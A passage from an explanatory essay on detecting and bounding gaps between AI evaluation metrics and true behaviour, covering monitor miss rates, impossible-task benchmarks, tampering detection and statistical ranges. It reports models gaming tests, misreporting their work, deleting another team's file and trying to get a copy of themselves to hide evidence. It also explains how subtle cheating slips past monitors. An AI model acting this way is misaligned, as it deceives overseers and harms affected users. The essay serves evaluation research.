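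A model may therefore behave better in tests than in real use if it guesses the purpose correctly, and worse if it guesses wrongly. The line peralice added said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which came closer to giving the purpose than a bare announcement would. This might explain why it had an effect on Fable 5.2 when OpenAI's announcement had none, though the two teams also used different models and tasks. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* found that awareness of a test usually reduces misbehaviour, with notable exceptions.

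Developers can estimate how often a model suspects a test by examining its internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which reviewers connected such a suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

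### When the detected rate falls

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It detected so much that the model's estimated time horizon was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. That December, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of runs on a new benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

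Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes overstepping boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

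METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their results don't measure a fall from one model to the next. But even if the same test had shown a fall, it would have been ambiguous. Let *G* be the true rate of cheating and *d* the chance that the evaluator detects it when it happens. If there are no false alarms, the detected rate is

$$M = d \times G.$$

Suppose it drops from 10% to 2%:

| | True rate (*G*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Detected rate (*M*) |
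|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After, if only behaviour improved | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| After, if only concealment improved | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| After, if both improved | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| After, if cheating doubled | 40% | 5% | 2% |

False alarms also matter when cheating is very rare. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs will report a 1% cheating rate for a model that never cheats.

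Detection can get worse even if the model has no plan to deceive. Suppose a model uses a crude trick in 10% of runs and a subtle one in another 10%, and a monitor catches 90% of the crude tricks and 10% of the subtle ones. The monitor therefore detects cheating in 9% + 1% = 10% of runs. The developer then penalises whatever the monitor catches. If the model replaces every crude trick with a subtle one, it still cheats in 20% of runs, but the monitor detects cheating in only 2% of all runs. If it replaces the crude tricks with honest work instead, it cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor detects cheating in 1% of all runs.

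Checking the monitor beforehand won't necessarily reveal this. AISI used cheating that people had already found to estimate how much its monitor misses. People find crude tricks more easily than subtle ones, so the estimate will probably be too low for the cheating that is hardest to see.

The low rates on Gray Swan's benchmark probably partly reflect better training. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't easily train on them, and the high rates for some models show that the benchmark catches a lot of cheating. AISI's results also varied greatly between models, which suggests that training makes a difference. But a test that catches models cheating openly may do much worse when a model conceals its cheating.

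METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. OpenAI monitored internal use extensively and had not trained against the model's chain of thought. Such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

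METR worries about falls in the rate that nobody can explain. A low rate could still count in a model's favour if the developer had evidence that detection had stayed as good as before. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't provide this evidence, because gathering it takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Both readings can be partly right, as Fable 5.2 shows. It cheated in about 10% of runs in peralice's planted tests, against about 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the next best. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the two models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the size of the improvement depends on the test. At first, peralice took some runs flagged as cheating for false alarms because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in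 the account differed from those in the code in ways that changed what the solution did. Fable 5.2 seemed to take far fewer obvious shortcuts than Opus 5.5, but to misreport its work and exploit weak graders about as often.

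## Detecting a gap when the target cannot be observed

peralice didn't need to know how honest Fable 5.2 was to catch it misreporting its work, because the numbers in its account didn't match those in its code. Indirect detection generally works this way. An evaluator works out what else should be true if the metric tracks the target, and checks that instead. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but a passed check rules out only the gaps that would have made it fail.

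In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to follow a procedure, such as opening fifty files one at a time, and compared their replies with the software's log of their actions. Under default conditions, six models from 2024 and 2025 followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it ten times out of ten and took a shortcut every time. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The log is useful because the model doesn't write it, but it wouldn't reveal whether a model that opened all fifty files had ignored their contents.

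### Requirements kept out of training

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes testing AI systems the way a teacher might test students' understanding, with an exam the class wasn't prepared for. The paper represents what people want by a large collection of requirements, each with its own test cases, scoring method and pass mark. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Developers train the system on some requirements, then test it on others drawn at random from the whole collection.

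The "mis-alignment gap" is the average squared shortfall below the pass mark across the whole collection of requirements, minus the same average for the training requirements. A large gap means success in training was misleading. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also did well in training, since a system that misses every requirement by the same amount has no gap.

The cheapest version of the test accepts a system only if it passes every requirement drawn. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants to reject any system that misses the pass mark by more than *γ* on more than a share *ε* of all requirements. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a system below *δ*, it is enough to draw *n* requirements and test *k* cases of each, where

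$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}.$$

With *ε* and *δ* both at 5% and *γ* at 0.1, this takes 120 requirements with 35 cases each. Thirty-five cases reveal a badly missed requirement at least half the time, so if a system badly misses 5% of requirements, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing it. The chance that all 120 draws miss it is at most 0.975<sup>120</sup>, or about 4.8%. Measuring the size of the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes far more requirements, about 14,000 fresh ones with the simplest method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that for any method, halving the error roughly quadruples the number needed in the worst case.

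Their paper contains no experiments, but an earlier study of reward models tested a similar idea. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining and fine-tuning. On new human preferences about summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they looked interchangeable. Yet when one of them picked the best of several summaries, models from other pretraining runs scored its picks markedly lower than it did, which exposed a gap without any human ratings of those picks.

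How much a held-out proxy reveals depends on how it differs from the one used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with a larger reward model built from the same preference data, and with a general language model that had never seen those data. The general model revealed more reward hacking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly worry that an AI system writing the requirements might share blind spots with the system under test. Their guarantee covers only the requirements in the collection, so passing 120 of them is no evidence about one that nobody thought to include.

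### Disagreement between judges

If several reward models track the same target, they should give an answer similar scores. Developers can therefore treat disagreement as a warning, and average the scores so that individual mistakes partly cancel. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an average of five models from one pretraining run, and to 90% for five models from separate pretraining runs. Disagreement between the models also grew during reinforcement learning, which was some sign that the policy was producing outputs unlike the reward models' training data.

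But the models also shared some errors. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, and people did not prefer them to answers without lists. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists. Every reward model had come to favour lists, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why agreement can be so misleading. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own, all independent. For *J* judges,

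$$\text{error variance of the average} = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. Here are two panels of four judges, in which every individual judge is equally unreliable:

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
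|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| Panel B | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Someone who trusted agreement would choose panel A, whose average is much less accurate.

A bias that all the judges share cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates answers with lists by two points, the scores are the same as if lists made the answers two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

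They also estimated that a real panel of four judges provides as much information as about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The panel may provide more information than this estimate suggests, because they measured the errors against another learned judge. Any mistake by that judge enters all the measured errors equally and looks like a mistake the panel shares. A second reference judge with independent errors would remove this distortion, but good ones are hard to find. Two candidates had a correlation with each other of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

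Training against an ensemble of judges can have much the same result as training against one judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward less noisy. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### Following the correlation during training

A developer with gold labels for some training outputs can track the correlation between the proxy and the target during training. Sahoo and Shenk did this in *Better Call Reward* (2026) with an 8-billion-parameter model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded the target, whether the answers matched an answer key, but didn't use it for training.

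The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on separate questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The correlation between reward and correctness, over a moving window of 128 outputs, ended at −0.02. The model had mostly stopped answering. Its responses grew until they hit a 256-token limit, often before reaching the "yes" or "no" line, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

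The correlation showed that the reward was a bad proxy. It was much less useful as a warning, because it stayed near zero for most of training and didn't show when accuracy collapsed. With a window of 128, chance alone can also move a correlation by about 0.09 in either direction. More fundamentally, a correlation compares outputs within a window, so it doesn't change if every output gets worse by the same amount. It can also fall while the target improves, as it does among the top scorers when errors are normally distributed.

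Tracking average levels of the target avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose what to average. Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. On the separate questions, the average works out to 0.10 before training and about 0.035 after. A developer watching only that average would have seen a small decline, because wrong answers had disappeared along with right ones.

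### Wrong signs in subgroups

Suppose that watching more videos this week makes new users two percentage points more likely to stay with a service, but makes heavy users five points less likely to stay because they tire of it. If 90% of users are new and the rest are heavy users, the average effect is +1.3 points, so watch time looks like a good proxy for retention even though maximising it drives heavy users away. An evaluator can catch this by calculating the relation between watch time and retention separately for each group and checking whether any group's is negative.

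*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) compared an early measure of engagement with the long-term outcome in simulated product experiments built from two public datasets. The two moved in the same direction in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of 30 video experiments. Within subgroups, however, the early measure moved in the wrong direction 13% of the time for advertising and 68% of the time for video.

Both results are weaker evidence than they look. The long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the video ones, so a rule that approved every change would have matched the proxy's record. Amudala also counts the proxy as wrong in a subgroup when its direction there differs from the outcome's direction in the *whole population*. If a change harmed heavy users and the proxy showed it, this method would count a correct warning as an error. Comparing the proxy with the outcome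 in the same subgroup would be a better test.

Subgroup checks can still be useful for AI. In Gui and colleagues' data, some reward models did worse than random selection, but only on code, and an average over all tasks could have hidden this. However, small groups can show the wrong sign by chance, and the checks miss problems in groups that nobody thought to separate.

### Tasks with no honest solution

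A coding agent that passes its tests may have solved the problem or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It takes a task from an existing benchmark and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to return "false" for 7. The agent is told to follow the specification over the tests and not to modify the tests. An agent that obeys these instructions should never pass, so every pass exposes a gap between passing the tests and doing the task.

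A language model altered the tests and could have made mistakes. For tasks from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues therefore checked that both the original correct solution and the untouched program failed the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the alterations that changed a single expected value and 3.4% of those that added a contradictory test. They couldn't run this check on the shorter programming problems, which lacked standard solutions.

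GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-project tasks in which a single value had been altered, but only 2.9% of the corresponding short problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to a function so that the function could return different answers for the same input.

The rates depend heavily on the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% with an instruction to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On software projects, the option to hand the task back to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%.

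An impossible task shows what a model does when it cannot pass honestly. Ordinary tasks can usually be passed honestly, so subtracting the 76% pass rate from an ordinary benchmark score would not give the share of honest passes. The pass rate also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and a model that recognises the contradiction as a trap may behave better than usual. A pass doesn't prove bad intent either, since a model may sincerely conclude that the test reflects what the user wants.

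### Spotting tampered measurements

Even when evaluators have several measurements of the same outcome, an AI system might make all of them look good without achieving it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing ways to detect this. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted part, where good readings are sometimes fake. The detector has to separate real successes from fake ones in the untrusted part without seeing the true outcome of any example there.

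One dataset contains short programs about a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" act on the vault, and then three measurements check how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes a diamond. In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector rewrites the code that reports shine and description. The training set has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fake successes.

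When readings conflict, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. One promising method uses these failed attempts at tampering to detect successful ones. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to distinguish examples with conflicting readings from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every reading was good. The classifier beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. On the most realistic one, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, it did worse than the baselines despite more than 100,000 training examples.

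This method needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, and a system that tampers flawlessly, or only when it is sure to succeed, wouldn't supply any. The researchers also designed the fakes in these datasets, and a system trained by reinforcement learning might tamper in other ways.

Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection looks more broadly for outputs that a model produces by unusual internal processes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same parts of a model's parameters. An output is suspect if it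 has little in common with any trusted example by this measure. However, an honest solution to a new kind of problem could also look unusual, so the trusted examples need to cover a wide range of honest work.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

To find a monitor's miss rate, evaluators run it on cases of cheating identified independently of the monitor and count how many it fails to flag. Impossible tasks are a convenient source of these cases because every pass counts as cheating, whether or not a person would have noticed it. Using them avoids a bias in AISI's estimate, which used cheating that people had already found.

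Zhong and colleagues collected 193 such passes on short problems and 2,371 on software projects, and gave the transcripts to language-model monitors. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one case they missed, an agent had to stop a program from relying on outdated option names. The agent kept giving those names priority, as the altered test required, and called this "backward compatibility", an explanation the monitor accepted.

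A miss rate measured on one kind of task can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an agent's runs on software projects, with no false alarms. An evaluator who had tested the monitor only on short problems, where it catches about 87% of cheating, would divide 10% by 0.87 and estimate that the agent cheats in 11.5% of runs. If the monitor catches only 42% of cheating on software projects, the agent cheats in 24% of runs.

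Collecting more examples of one kind of cheating doesn't show whether a monitor would catch other kinds. If a monitor catches all of 300 known cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than about 1% of cases like those. But the known cases in *ImpossibleBench* all involve passing a test that contradicts the specification, so they provide little evidence about whether the monitor would notice an agent deleting another team's files, or getting a copy of itself to hide evidence. Evaluators can extend the estimate to new kinds of cheating as they think of them, but not to a method that only the model has found.

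### Training against a detector

If a developer penalises whatever a good detector catches, the detector becomes another proxy, and the model may shift from crude exploits to subtle ones that the detector misses.

Johnston and colleagues suggest using detectors to find anomalous training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. Even this partial use of a detector creates some pressure toward cheating that it misses, because that cheating is still rewarded after the flagged examples are discarded.

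Developers can keep the detector out of training, as OpenAI did with the monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. This removes the direct incentive to evade the detector, but the detector must also measure something different from the reward. Sahoo and Shenk had a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how much a response merely looked like legal work. The score was never part of the reward, but it depended mainly on length, which the reward favored. During training, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and varied so little between responses that it could no longer distinguish them.

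A detector can also influence training through the developer's decisions. If a model fails the check, the developer will change something and try again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore limit their guarantee to a system fixed before the evaluation. If the developer uses the results to choose or modify the system, they call for new independent tests or an analysis that accounts for the selection. In the earlier example, a bad system had at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 requirements. If a developer produced 14 bad systems in a row and gave each one a fresh test, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 51%.

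That kind of leak is fairly easy to correct. Raising the number of fresh requirements from 120 to 226 per attempt would bring the chance of at least one false pass across all 14 attempts back to 5%. But drawing fresh requirements doesn't help detect a failure that no requirement covers. A system with only that failure passes every time, and a developer who keeps trying until something passes may well end up with such a system.

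## Putting limits on the error in a measurement

A system that passes every check may still be worse than its score suggests, and people who act on the score will want to know by how much. Sometimes they can calculate a range that must contain the true value. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, so it helps to first find the range that requires almost none. All these ranges apply to the system in its current state, and further training can move the true value outside them.

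### Reporting every value the data allow

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski considered how to estimate the share of homeless people who have a home six months later, when interviewers can find only some of the people they first spoke to. Researchers often assume that the missing people fared like the rest. Manski asked which answers remain possible without that assumption. This approach, called partial identification, reports every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions, even if that leaves a range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews the research that grew out of it.

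Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, and engineers check 900 of them and find that 80% work. That makes 720 working programs. The 100 unchecked ones could all fail or all work, so the system's true success rate *G* is between 72% and 82%. If *c* is the share checked and *y* the success rate among those, then

$$c\,y \;\le\; G \;\le\; c\,y + (1-c).$$

The range is as wide as the share of programs that nobody checked. Checking 9,000 programs out of 10,000 would leave it just as wide if the unchecked share stayed at 10%, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. For ratings on a scale from 1 to *K*, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width is *K* − 1 times the missing share. If 10% of the ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the average could lie anywhere in a range 0.4 points wide.

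To get a single number, the engineers could assume that unchecked programs work as often as checked ones. They can't test this with their data, and it would be a bad assumption if they had skipped the programs that were hardest to read. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) places such assumptions on a scale, according to how far they allow the two groups to differ. If the success rates must be equal, the estimate is 80%. If they may differ by up to 10 points, it is 79% to 81%, and with no limit it is 72% to 82% again. Readers can then see how much of the precision comes from the data and how much from the assumption.

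The calculation needs a worst and a best possible outcome. The average cost of a program's mistakes, for example, would have no upper limit, because the mistakes in a single unchecked program could cost any amount. The engineers could still put limits on the median, because with 90% of programs checked, the true median cost must be between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the costs they found.

Sometimes outcomes are missing because someone made a different decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluates an algorithm that advises judges. When a judge overrules the algorithm, nobody learns what would have happened if the judge had followed it, so the range for the difference between their error rates widens the more often they disagree.

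### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model's cheating made its 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) very hard to estimate. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

A run like this doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. The outcome METR wanted is missing, just as it is for a program that nobody checked. METR tried three ways of dealing with these runs, and each amounts to an assumption about the missing outcomes:

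| Treatment of cheating | Implied assumption | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | The model could not have done any of these runs honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | It could have done all of them honestly | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Drop the runs | It would have done as well on them as on other runs of similar length | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

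The first two estimates are the ends of a range, like the one for the unchecked programs, and differ by a factor of about 24. The lower one is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The higher one, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the top of the interval in the last row is more than five years of full-time work.

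The horizon moves so much because the model was near the limit of the test. With the typical curve from METR's original study, a model has a horizon of about 200 hours if it succeeds on 90% of 16-hour tasks, and about 490 hours if it succeeds on 95%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. At six runs per task, a difference of five percentage points on those tasks is one or two runs.

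METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but the result depends heavily on which runs METR identifies as cheating. The 11.3 hours it produced isn't a safe lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed was counted as honest success.

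METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. Using outside evidence is a sensible way to narrow a range, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and an argument from the trend would fail for a model that broke the trend.

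Other choices in the analysis matter less, though they could change which of two similar models ranks higher. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

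### Chains of proxies

Evaluators often check a metric against something that is itself a proxy. An automatic judge's scores might have a correlation of 0.7 with ratings from ordinary users, and those ratings might have a correlation of 0.7 with experts' verdicts on whether the answers are correct. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' verdicts could then be anything from −0.02 to 1, so the two known correlations don't establish that the judge is a fair guide to correctness.

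*When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. Rescale the judge's scores *X*, the users' ratings *Y* and the experts' verdicts *Z* so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *a* is the correlation of *X* with *Y*, and *b* that of *Y* with *Z*, then

$$X = aY + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,H, \qquad Z = bY + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,K.$$

Here *H* and *K* are the parts of the scores and verdicts that the ratings don't predict. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with *Y*. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

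$$\rho(X,Z) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho(H,K).$$

The correlation between the leftovers, *ρ(H,K)*, can be anything from −1 to 1, so when *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the result can be anywhere within 0.51 of 0.49.

The top of the range would occur if the judge and the experts responded to exactly the same things and the users' ratings were a noisier version of theirs. The bottom would occur if whatever sways the judge but not the users (perhaps a knowing tone) accompanied mistakes that only experts notice.

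Two equally strong links guarantee a positive correlation only if each is above about 0.71. The guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer. If every link is 0.9, two links guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62, three guarantee at least 0.22, and four don't guarantee a positive correlation.

The middle of the range, *ab*, is correct if the leftovers are unrelated. It is also the average over all possible arrangements if each is equally likely, so 0.49 is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else. But an evaluator usually knows something about what the judge and the experts respond to, and can often avoid the chain by having experts check a sample of the judge's scores.

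### Three proxies for one target

With three proxies whose errors are independent, evaluators can estimate how good each one is without ever observing the target. Let *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub> be the proxies' correlations with the target. If the target is the only thing the proxies have in common, the leftover term in the last formula disappears and each pair's correlation is a simple product:

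$$r_{12}=q_1q_2, \qquad r_{13}=q_1q_3, \qquad r_{23}=q_2q_3.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves *q*<sub>1</sub>²:

$$q_1=\sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

For instance, an evaluator might have a model's score, a user's rating and an automatic test result for each answer. If the correlations are 0.48 between score and rating, 0.40 between score and test, and 0.30 between rating and test, the score's correlation with the target is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8. The same method gives 0.6 for the rating and 0.5 for the test. The evaluator has to assume that higher readings mean more of the target, since reversing all three proxies would leave these correlations unchanged.

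The method fails badly if two proxies share errors. If three proxies each have a true correlation of 0.5 with the target and their errors are independent, every pair has a correlation of 0.25, and the formula correctly returns 0.5. But if the first two are language models trained on similar data, their shared mistakes might raise the correlation between them to 0.6. The formula then gives √(0.6 × 0.25 / 0.25), or about 0.77, for each of those two, and 0.32 for the third, whose errors are still independent. An evaluator who trusted these figures would discard the third proxy, the only one that could reveal the mistakes the other two share.

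Three correlations can't reveal this problem because they are only just enough to calculate three unknowns. A fourth proxy brings the number of correlations to six, which is enough to test the assumption that all the errors are independent. If they are, *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> must equal *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub>. With a fourth proxy of quality 0.5 and independent errors, the first product would be 0.15 and the second about 0.06, so the assumption would fail the test. But if all four proxies shared errors equally and every correlation were 0.6, the assumption would pass and every proxy would appear to have a quality of 0.77.

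An evaluator who suspects shared errors can report a range. If the first two proxies are equally good and their errors have a correlation *e*, then

$$q^2=\frac{0.6-e}{1-e}.$$

For values of *e* between 0 and 0.5, the quality of the first two proxies is between 0.77 and 0.45, and the quality of the third is between 0.32 and 0.56. The data therefore don't show which proxy is best.

Ranges can also replace single estimates for pass-or-fail labels. If a model calls 90% of messages safe and 80% really are safe, it is right about 70% to 90% of the messages, depending on how much the two groups overlap. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) develops an algorithm for calculating such limits on a model's performance from several unreliable labels, without any correct labels.

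### Correcting a judge with some gold labels

A few gold labels can limit the error in a measurement better than any number of extra proxies. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic ones. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that a judge model is biased and correcting for the bias, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

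Suppose a judge model passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and the judge's pass rate is six points higher than the people's. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 80 − 6 = 74%.

The interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, as well as on the average difference. Say the judge passed 20 answers that people failed, and failed eight that people passed. The net difference is 12 out of 200, or six points. Scoring each disagreement as +1 or −1 and each agreement as 0 gives a variance of 28/200 − 0.06², or about 0.136. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

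$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.136}{200}} \approx 0.026,$$

which makes the 95% interval about 69% to 79%.

Without the correction, the interval would have been 79.2% to 80.8%, which is narrow but probably wrong. With only the 200 human labels and the same 74% pass rate, it would have been about 68% to 80%. The judge therefore added about as much information as 75 more human labels would have. If its only mistakes had been 12 false passes, the interval would have been 71% to 77%, and the judge would have added as much information as about 450 extra labels.

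Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks. Having the judge score a million answers would hardly narrow the interval, but checking 800 answers by hand would halve it. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about a fifth of answers, the 200 human labels alone would give a narrower interval than the combined estimate. A later version of the method deals with this by giving less weight to a less informative judge.

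The correction makes the judge agree with the human checkers on average, so it carries over any bias they have. If the checkers pass enough incorrect answers to overstate the rate by four points, the true rate is 70%, and more labels will only narrow the interval around 74%. With 20,000 labels, the interval would run from about 73% to 75% and exclude the true rate. Someone who knows only that the checkers overstate the rate by between zero and four points can lower the bottom of the original interval by four points, to 65%.

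The six-point correction also applies only to the kind of answers that people checked. After more training, the judge might pass 90% of the system's answers because the system has become better at getting bad answers past it. Subtracting six points would give 84%, but if the judge's pass rate is now 20 points too high, the true rate is 70%. People therefore need to check a new random sample of answers each time the system changes.

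### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Developers often can't collect labels for the conditions they care most about, because the system hasn't run in them yet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an agent's past behaviour reveals about its choices in new conditions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it.

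Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients with normal blood pressure, A helps everyone and B helps half. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Which treatment will it choose?

For the 40%, the AI knows what to expect. The other 60% have never had normal blood pressure, so observers can't tell what the AI expects for them. It may expect A to help anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B to help anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI may therefore rate A as better than B by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40, so observers can't rule out either choice. The calculation is the same as for unchecked programs, with the 60% in place of the missing outcomes.

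If 80% of patients had started with normal blood pressure, A would help at least 80% and B at most 60%. Observers could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. With these response rates, they can be sure whenever more than two-thirds of patients start with normal blood pressure. Watching the agent in several different environments also narrows the range.

Bellot and colleagues then weaken their assumptions. The table gives the limits on how much better the AI may expect A to be than B, in percentage points:

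| Assumption | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model is exactly right about the observed environment | −40 | +80 |
| The model is slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance) | −55 | +88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which includes at least 90% of the patients who count as healthy on the official measure | −64 | +82 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −100 | +100 |

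In the third case, the proxy gap is inside the agent, which has learned a goal that only resembles the one people measure. Its behaviour still provides some information as long as people can say how closely the two goals agree in the observed environment, even if they don't know how closely the goals will agree in the new one. If they can't say how closely the goals agree in the observed environment, the limits go back to −100 and +100.

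Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observed behaviour can show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. The same record of behaviour can be consistent with both complete fairness and serious unfairness.

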